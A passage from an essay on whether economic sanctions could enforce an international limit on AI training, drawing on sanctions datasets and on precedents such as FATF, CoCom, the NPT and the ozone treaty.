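The third release of *The Global Sanctions Data Base* is larger still, with 1,325 cases from 1950 to 2022, and it separates unilateral from multilateral sanctions. When Gabriel Felbermayr and colleagues introduced the first version in 2020, they reported that the success rate rose until 1995 and then fell. They judged success largely from official statements and press reports, and governments have reason to exaggerate their achievements. The fall may mean that governments now sanction more stubborn targets, or that recent sanctions have had less time to work, but it gives no sign that growing experience has made sanctions more effective.

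### Choosing between a hegemon, a bloc and a body

Drezner's results give limited support to enforcement by one dominant power. A state acting alone does better than a loose coalition because no partner can desert it. But having the United States as the main sender after 1945 made no significant difference. His model includes the target's losses as a separate variable, so American economic power may still matter because of the damage it can do. He also assumes that a lone sender is less likely to reverse itself, but the American reversals on chip exports in 2025 cast doubt on this. A target can wait for a single government to change its policy, just as it can wait for a coalition to split.

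The studies suggest that a bloc's organisation matters more than its size. An institution in these data need not include most of the world, and NATO and the European Community both count as institutions. The unpublished understanding between the United States, the Netherlands and Japan on chipmaking machines looks more like a loose coalition. A standing organisation could record each member's commitments, compensate those that lost most, and make quiet withdrawal harder. Nordhaus's climate club and the middle-power plan of Amadori and colleagues are both meant to achieve this with penalties fixed in advance.

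Enforcement worked best when an organisation made the decision and many states took part, including those with the economic power to hurt the target. For AI, a body could judge whether a country had broken the rules, state a single demand and say what would end the penalty. The countries that control chips, cloud services and large banks would then apply the penalty. FATF comes close to this model, since its members make the finding and banks impose most of the penalty. The use of force to free Kuwait was another example, since the Security Council authorised it in 1990 and the United States supplied most of the troops.

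Limiting a penalty to a single demand also protects the states that comply. If the United States used a penalty for illegal AI training to demand trade concessions as well, its partners would have less reason to join. Keeping the penalty to one issue therefore helps enforcement and is fair to weaker states.

An obvious weakness of the combination is that it does not reliably restrain the strong states. In 2003 the United States and Britain went to war when the Council would not authorise it, and in 2024 Russia ended the monitoring of sanctions it had voted for. Large datasets cannot show how to prevent this, because they record very few penalties against such powerful states.

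### Limits of the historical analogy

Even successful sanctions are slow compared with AI development. In Pape's recount, the eight episodes in which sanctions succeeded or might have succeeded lasted 14 months on average, while the 18 settled by force lasted 30. A large data centre could exceed MIRI's training limit within hours. A penalty imposed after the breach would usually come too late to stop that training run, although it could still discourage the next one. Enforcement would have to rely on threats made beforehand, which Drezner found had the highest success rate, or on keeping violators from ever having enough chips.

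The success rates are weak evidence about withholding chips, because withholding them can work without persuading anyone. Pape calls this kind of measure a strategic embargo and leaves it out of his count. The 1990 edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* included attempts to weaken a country's military capacity and reported success in two of ten, both Allied blockades in the world wars. CoCom and the present controls on China are closer precedents for withholding technology, but neither enforced a limit that the target had accepted.

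Every dataset also leaves out any reprocessing plant or training run that stayed hidden, so the published rates describe only what happens after a violation is detected. Violations would be harder to detect in AI than in nuclear work, because nuclear work leaves uranium traces, while a data centre looks the same whatever its chips are doing.

The likely enforcers of an AI agreement are also the leading developers. The NPT is a partial precedent, because its strongest enforcers already had nuclear weapons, but a South Korean arsenal would not have overtaken the American one. An AI enforcer would restrain states that might overtake it, and could gain commercially from every rival it held back. Other governments would find it hard to tell whether it was enforcing the agreement or protecting its lead. The ozone treaty largely avoided this problem because the main CFC producers gave up the same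 chemicals they wanted other countries to give up.

There is the least data on the case in which the United States and China, the two leading AI developers, would have to restrain each other. In the episodes that Hufbauer and colleagues studied, the sender's economy was typically about 105 times the size of the target's. They found that relative size made little difference to success, even when the sender's economy was no more than ten times larger. But the American economy is only about one and a half times the size of China's at market exchange rates, and China has nuclear weapons and its own chokepoints. The closest evidence is the Busan truce of 2025, in which both governments suspended their penalties and neither accepted a limit on AI.
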